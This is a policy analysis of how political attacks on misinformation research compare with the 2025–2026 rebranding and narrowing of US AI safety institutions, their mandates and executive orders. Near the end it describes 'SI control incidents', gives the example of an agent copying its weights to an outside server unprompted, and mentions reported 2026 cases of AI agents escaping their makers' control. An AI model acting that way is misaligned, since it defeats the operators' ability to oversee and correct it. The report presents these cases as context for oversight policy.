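The academics had less money and less legal protection than the platforms. Stanford University founded its Internet Observatory in 2019 to study abuse on social networks, including child exploitation and false claims about elections. The Observatory and the University of Washington ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which spent 11 weeks in 2020 searching for election falsehoods and sent the platforms more than 600 "tickets" about questionable posts.

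Scientific American's *Experts Fighting Online Misinformation ‘Vindicated’ by Supreme Court Ruling* reports that platforms labeled, removed or restricted about 35% of what the researchers flagged. The platforms evidently felt free to ignore the rest, so the researchers weren't giving orders. A successor project on COVID-19 found more than 900 problematic posts in 2021 and referred the 174 most serious to health authorities and the platforms.

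Most of the false election narratives were associated with the political right. This doesn't prove the researchers were biased, since the main falsehood that year was that Donald Trump had won. But a team whose findings mostly count against one party will look partisan to that party's supporters even if every finding is correct.

Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times, and that Stanford spent millions of dollars defending them. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. His committee included undergraduates and graduate students in its requests and published their names.

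The observatory also found it harder to raise money. It had started with a Hewlett Foundation grant and was awarded $748,437 by the National Science Foundation in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, an advocacy site that tracks nonprofit funding. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reports that by June 2024 it was struggling to pay for its work. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left in November 2023. Stanford didn't renew research manager Renée DiResta's contract, and the remaining staff were told to look for other jobs. "Free speech wins again!" Jordan posted. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* report that most of the staff had gone.

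Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. Jeff Hancock, who took over as director, said that fear of lawsuits and congressional inquiries had nothing to do with ending the rapid election work. He acknowledged trouble raising money and said he had brought the observatory into line with his own research interests. Hancock presumably knows his own reasons, but the political attacks may still have contributed by putting off donors and making the previous leaders more willing to leave.

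Conservative groups and Republican politicians also targeted the University of Washington. Its team of about 20 researchers said it would keep studying rumors during the 2024 election, according to GeekWire. The team had two years left on a five-year, $2.25 million National Science Foundation grant shared with partners. However, it no longer planned to report posts to platforms, a job Stanford had done. Stanford's researchers also planned to keep working on election misinformation that year, according to Scientific American. Some research on falsehoods therefore survived the attacks at both universities, but the reporting of individual posts to companies did not.

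Stamos and DiResta replied that the attacks had no merit and that the committee was trying to suppress research protected by the First Amendment. This is a strong legal argument, since a professor who tells Facebook that a post is false can't punish Facebook for leaving it up. It answers the political complaint less completely. The researchers received federal money and sent some of their reports to federal agencies, so it was reasonable to ask how independent of the government they were, but not to publish students' names to find out.

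### Changes at the companies and the State Department

Company policy changed as well. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut off academics' access to its data, and by mid-2024 many other platforms had backed away from moderating posts for accuracy, Scientific American reports. Commercial motives and changes of ownership played a part, so politics can't explain all of this. By February 2025, though, Jordan was quoting Meta, which owns Facebook, as an ally. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025), he cites the company's call to "push back on governments around the world".

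The State Department lost its Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda. The office had supported companies that also rated American news sites for reliability, and two conservative outlets with poor ratings, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued over that support. Many conservatives came to see the office as a center of censorship because of the lawsuit and allegations based on the "Twitter Files", internal Twitter documents that Musk promoted. Congress cut off the office's funding in late 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025.

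### The settlements of 2026

The government then changed sides in the lawsuits. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans by pressuring platforms. Two of the doctors who had sued joined his administration, one as head of the National Institutes of Health, and withdrew from the case. In March 2026 the Justice Department and the remaining plaintiffs settled.

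The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The ban lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials can still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they don't threaten it. If they break the rule and don't correct the violation, the court can only order them to retract the statement. The government also agreed that, when the plaintiffs claim their legal costs, it won't dispute that they won.

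The parties to the consent decree admitted nothing and agreed that it is not evidence for any allegation. Even so, the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that the relevant passage only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and that the laptop report and the 2020 election both came before Biden took office. She argues that the defendant by then wanted to lose, so neither side had a reason to dispute the allegations.

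DiResta was a target of the campaign and has an obvious interest in this reading, but the text of the decree supports it. The Justice Department (2026) makes a better argument than Missouri does by citing the Louisiana court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove certain plaintiffs. But an early finding of probability is not a verdict, and Barrett had rejected much of the same court's reasoning in the Missouri case.

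Supporters of free speech still had reason to welcome the settlement. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes the *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which thought future litigants could cite the settlement against other officials who bully companies.

A second settlement, in April 2026, ended the Daily Wire case. It bars the State Department until January 2036 from funding, promoting or helping to develop tools intended to suppress or fact-check Americans' protected speech. The department must also train staff on the terms and send the two outlets a letter each year confirming that it has complied. It can still counter foreign propaganda, but anyone who runs such a project now has to consider whether an American publisher might complain.

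DiResta worries that later readers, including AI systems, will mistake these official-looking documents for judgments. If asked whether a court found that the Biden administration censored social media, a chatbot should say that the trial judge thought it likely, the Supreme Court threw out his order without deciding the question, and the parties then settled. A model that presented the government's current description as a finding would be deferring to the government.

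### Congress turns to AI companies

Jordan extended his inquiry to AI soon after Google's Gemini generated inaccurate historical images. NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024) describes a March 2024 letter in which he asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, for documents on whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded" with companies to censor lawful speech in AI. He also sought out individual employees, as his committee had at Stanford, asking to interview the senior product director for Gemini and the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

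A year later, in March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 companies asking for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but also Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The same 16 companies had signed that administration's voluntary commitments on AI safety, so the committee may have used the signatories as its list. If so, promising to test models for dangerous abilities was enough to bring a company into an inquiry about censorship.

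In February 2025, shortly before the letters to the 16, the House Judiciary Committee had also subpoenaed eight technology companies about how they complied with foreign governments' rules on online speech. In November 2025 it subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how the company was complying with content rules in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). The committee later wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that earlier subpoenas covered their contacts with European officials, according to its *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The companies had already handed over thousands of documents.

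Some of the people are the same as well. Andrew Bailey was one of the states' lawyers in the Supreme Court case, where he argued that officials must not pressure companies over speech. He then wrote to companies as Missouri's attorney general to complain that their chatbots had ranked Trump last on antisemitism.

Democrats have made the same objection to Republican pressure on AI companies. In letters published by his office, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged the companies to fight the order behind the neutrality mandate. He argued that the government shouldn't use its purchasing power to pressure them into adopting political viewpoints, and that Republicans mistake "fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". His evidence included a statement by Grok that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. This is weak evidence, because a model's statements about its own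 training are often unreliable.

The law limits such pressure more clearly when the government regulates than when it buys. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sends Social Media Laws Back to Lower Courts* reports that in July 2024, in a case about state laws on content moderation, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring every chatbot to be balanced would probably conflict with that principle. A condition on government purchases is easier to defend in court, which may be one reason the administration chose to act through procurement.

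### How far the comparison with AI safety teams holds

AI safety teams are most exposed where their work resembles content moderation. People who write a chatbot's rules on hateful language or election claims do much the same job as a platform's trust and safety staff, and could easily move between the two. Testing whether a model will deceive its developer or help build a weapon is quite different work, but companies and their critics call all of it "safety". The Trump administration has removed the word from the name of the government's AI safety institute.

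AI developers are less dependent on grants than the Stanford group was. That group relied on donors, who can avoid controversy by funding something else. A developer pays its safety staff from its own revenue and investment, so politicians can't cut off their funding by scaring foundations, but officials can threaten the contracts of developers that sell to the government. University groups that study AI don't have the protection of their own revenue.

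A chatbot's individual decisions are also harder to see than a social media platform's. Every removed post had an author who could complain to a reporter or join a lawsuit. When a chatbot refuses a request, nobody's published words disappear, and the user can often rephrase the question or try another model. A single ridiculous answer can still spread as a screenshot, as Gemini's pictures did, and bring a letter from Congress. Users rarely see the effects of training a model not to deceive or help make weapons, so that work is harder to attack. It is also harder to defend, because voters never see the harm it prevents.

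AI developers probably need their safety work more than platforms needed fact checks. A platform can sell advertising next to a false post. A business that gives its customers a chatbot wants one that follows instructions and doesn't insult anyone, and developers use the same kind of training for that as for refusing dangerous requests. But this commercial need protects only the work that customers notice, and few would cancel a subscription because a developer had stopped studying a rare danger.

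Whether the parties disagree about a harm may be the best predictor of which safety work is at risk. When Stanford ended the observatory's rapid-response work on elections, it kept the research on child safety, the journal and the annual conference. Both kinds of research came from the same lab, which faced the same lawsuits throughout, but hardly anyone in either party defends child exploitation. By that measure, work to stop AI models from helping with nerve agents should be fairly secure, while rules about pronouns or election claims should be at risk.

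Opinions about a harm can change, though. Facebook removed false claims about vaccines in 2018 without a national argument, but three years later vaccines were at the center of one. Limits on autonomous weapons don't favor either party, yet the president called Anthropic "woke" for insisting on them. The child safety researchers at Stanford kept their project but lost most of the colleagues around them. A developer that has one team, under one name, handle both weapons testing and rules on political speech risks similar damage to its weapons testing.

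## Whether politicization has weakened support for alignment research

Political hostility to "AI safety" has changed what the United States government calls safety work and which topics it supports. It is much harder to show that the hostility has reduced alignment research, which includes testing whether a model deceives its developers or escapes their control. Companies and universities do much of that research, so the work of the government's institute is only a partial measure of support.

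### Names and mandates

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and NIST set up a consortium of outside partners. In the consortium's founding notice (Federal Register, 2023), NIST gave its reasons for the project as "aligning AI with our societal norms and values and keeping the public safe".

In March 2025 NIST gave the institute's partners a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired article, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Instead, it asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed work on tools for tracing the origin of content and labeling synthetic content.

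Partners could see from the changed list of skills which work the government now wanted, though changing a list doesn't stop anyone from studying a subject. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists at an agency that has long guarded its apolitical reputation.

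Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would check foreign models for backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior.

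Lutnick's list of duties doesn't include fairness, misinformation or alignment. But a method that finds covert behavior in a Chinese model would probably work on an American one too, so some alignment research fits the new mandate under another name.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the institute's survival as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Tests for dangerous capabilities continued, consistent with MLex's view, but work on social topics mostly stopped, which fits Carvao's.

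The word "safety" was removed from the consortium's name in May 2026. FedScoop lists the consortium's six new task groups. One covers the "bias and limitations of generative tools" and could study unfairness, ideological slant or both. Another covers chemical and biological security. NIST described that group as "restarting" from the consortium's earlier form, so even work that neither party opposes had lapsed for a time.

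*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House order of 29 September, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In its current invitation to join the consortium, NIST says it wants techniques and metrics "to promote the development of super intelligence (SI)".

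### Britain's parallel change

Britain made a similar change before the United States did. In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reports that the British government explicitly dropped societal issues such as bias and AI-fueled disinformation from the institute's focus.

Britain had a Labour government, so Republican dislike of the word "safety" can't be the direct cause. British ministers may still have wanted to stay close to Washington. Vice President JD Vance had used the summit to call for less regulation, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration.

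The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* suggests two broader reasons for the shift from "safety" to "security". Governments increasingly treat AI as a form of national power, and some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. The first reason would apply whichever party was in power.

### Money, staff and published results

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the roughly $80 million Britain spends on its institute. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names and moved away from bias and misinformation, yet Britain still funds its institute at that level, so a government can evidently abandon the partisan topics and keep paying for the rest. The comparison doesn't show that politics reduced American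 funding.

Staffing at the American institute has been unstable. In February 2025 Fortune discussed its possible gutting, although Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing. The institute survived but has since lost staff, according to the Associated Press. The government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

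CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Outsiders had been able to compare its published tests of Chinese models with academic audits. If it now tests American models without publishing, researchers can't check its methods, and the public can't learn what it found.

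Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Neither outcome has been documented.

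University researchers depend more on grants, and the administration has cut federal science well beyond AI. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised the government on research. In July 2025, hundreds of employees of NASA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded the Stanford and University of Washington misinformation teams, signed letters of protest, according to AIP (2025). AIP also describes steep planned cuts to wind and solar power research. An alignment researcher who lost a federal grant in these years may therefore have lost it for reasons unrelated to AI.

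### Access to the most advanced models

Safety researchers in government also need models to test. Under Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. The Trump administration kept the arrangement voluntary and extended it in June 2026, but gave the main role to other agencies.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It works in three steps:

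1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

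The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. NIST has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the public may never see them. The order also directed the budget office to look for grant money for researchers who use advanced AI to detect software vulnerabilities, which could help some university groups whose work counts as security.

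Industry influenced the terms of Trump's AI executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concerns about American competitiveness. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final order set the limit at 30 days, giving those officials nearly 80% of the reduction they wanted.

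On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but the Associated Press reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies do it. Outside evaluation also depends on the companies' cooperation. The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* pointed out that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select. A company can limit such an evaluator's access or stop using it.

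Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to examine risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. The force will also look at how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents.

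Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who argued that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, where CAISSI's testers work. The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

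### Safety work that continued as security work

The clearest example of alignment concerns continuing under a security label is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, security measures or human oversight.

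Suppose an agent copies its weights to an outside server during a test. If a hacker had hidden an instruction to do this in a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the event would be closer to an ordinary cyberattack. If the agent did it unprompted to finish its task, it would be a control incident. Alignment researchers have worried about this unprompted case for years.

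The Center for AI Policy distinguishes safety, which concerns a system's own faults, from security, which concerns attacks on it. By that distinction, a control incident is a safety problem because the AI system causes the harm. However, two of the three agencies that wrote the guidance are security agencies.

The practices are fairly demanding for voluntary guidance. Developers should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", restrict what each agent can reach, and be able to shut it down quickly. They should use independent outside auditors and resume training only when their leaders are satisfied with the safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a consortium group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment gave feedback on the text.

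Containing an agent is only part of alignment, though. Blocking a network connection can stop a model from copying itself, but it doesn't show why the model tried. Evaluating agents is also harder than checking their results. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

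Fairness, misinformation and the labeling of synthetic content fared worse. The AI Action Plan called for removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk guide, but also for NIST to build AI incidents into existing emergency practice. NIST presented the October practices as progress on the latter recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov.

Honesty research has no clear place in this division. The June order's test covers only cyber capabilities, and Lutnick's list of CAISI's duties doesn't include honesty. The consortium's group on bias and limitations could take it up, but these measures don't assign any agency to study how to make models honest, even though the government is asking vendors for truthful models.

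### Congress, the states and voters

Support in Congress still crosses party lines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Two Democrats and a Republican lead it, and it has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

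One bill shows how that support could become more partisan. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act together. Trahan has since been reworking it to require more reporting of safety incidents, add audits for AI systems that help build new models, and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

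Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, so she may not need many Republican votes in the House. But a bill that one party passes alone is easier for the other to repeal, and Trump could veto it.

The administration has also opposed some state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Edwards's *White House AI Action Plan* (2026). His stated reason concerned competition rather than biased models. He cited American leadership in AI and "dominance across many domains" in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

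Voters evidently care about AI, but it is less clear what they want done about it. In an NBC exit poll on 3 November, more than half said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The figure combines two issues, and some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or nearby construction. It also covers all voters together, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ about the risk of losing control of AI.

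### How strong the causal evidence is

Politicization is one of several possible causes, and the evidence for it is much better for some changes than for others.

| Change | Evidence of politicization | Main rival explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" removed from names | Lutnick's remarks about censorship | Competition with other countries, which may also explain Britain's change | Fairly strong |
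| Fairness and misinformation dropped | NIST's request to reduce "ideological bias" | A general move towards security | Strong |
| Low budget and staff departures | None that is direct | Cuts across science and changes of director | Weak |
| End of published test results | White House influence, which critics suspect | Secrecy about security, or deference to industry | Weak |
| Short, voluntary access to models | None that is direct | Lobbying and fear of losing ground to China | Weak |

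The best evidence that politicization weakened support is which topics lost it. General budget cuts should have affected research on chemical weapons and fairness about equally, but NIST restored its group on chemical and biological security after removing "AI fairness" from its partners' agreement. Competition with China could explain a preference for security, but not a request to remove ideological bias. The topics that lost the most support were also the ones that had made trust and safety teams targets.

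It is harder to explain why CAISSI stopped publishing results. The request that it report to the White House probably wasn't the cause, because that request was still recent in November and Congress was already asking about the missing results in August. Companies might prefer unflattering tests to stay private, but OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Industry didn't want all government testing to fail, even if some of its officials wanted less time for it.

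Events in 2026 built support for safety work and may have hidden some of the damage from politicization. According to a Mondaq analysis, the June order came about because models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order preceded the summer's reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. The incident practices also grew out of earlier work, in the 2025 plan and a NIST workshop in May 2026, though the summer's incidents may have sped them up. The accord and the Super Intelligence Force came after those reports and after an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning about AI's dangers.

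Grant records could settle more of the question. If, hypothetically, federal funding for all computer science fell by 30% and funding for alignment fell by 35%, at most 5 percentage points of the decline in alignment funding would need an explanation specific to alignment, such as politics. Researchers would have to read the proposals to classify the grants, because an applicant who now writes "security" instead of "safety" may be doing the same work as before.
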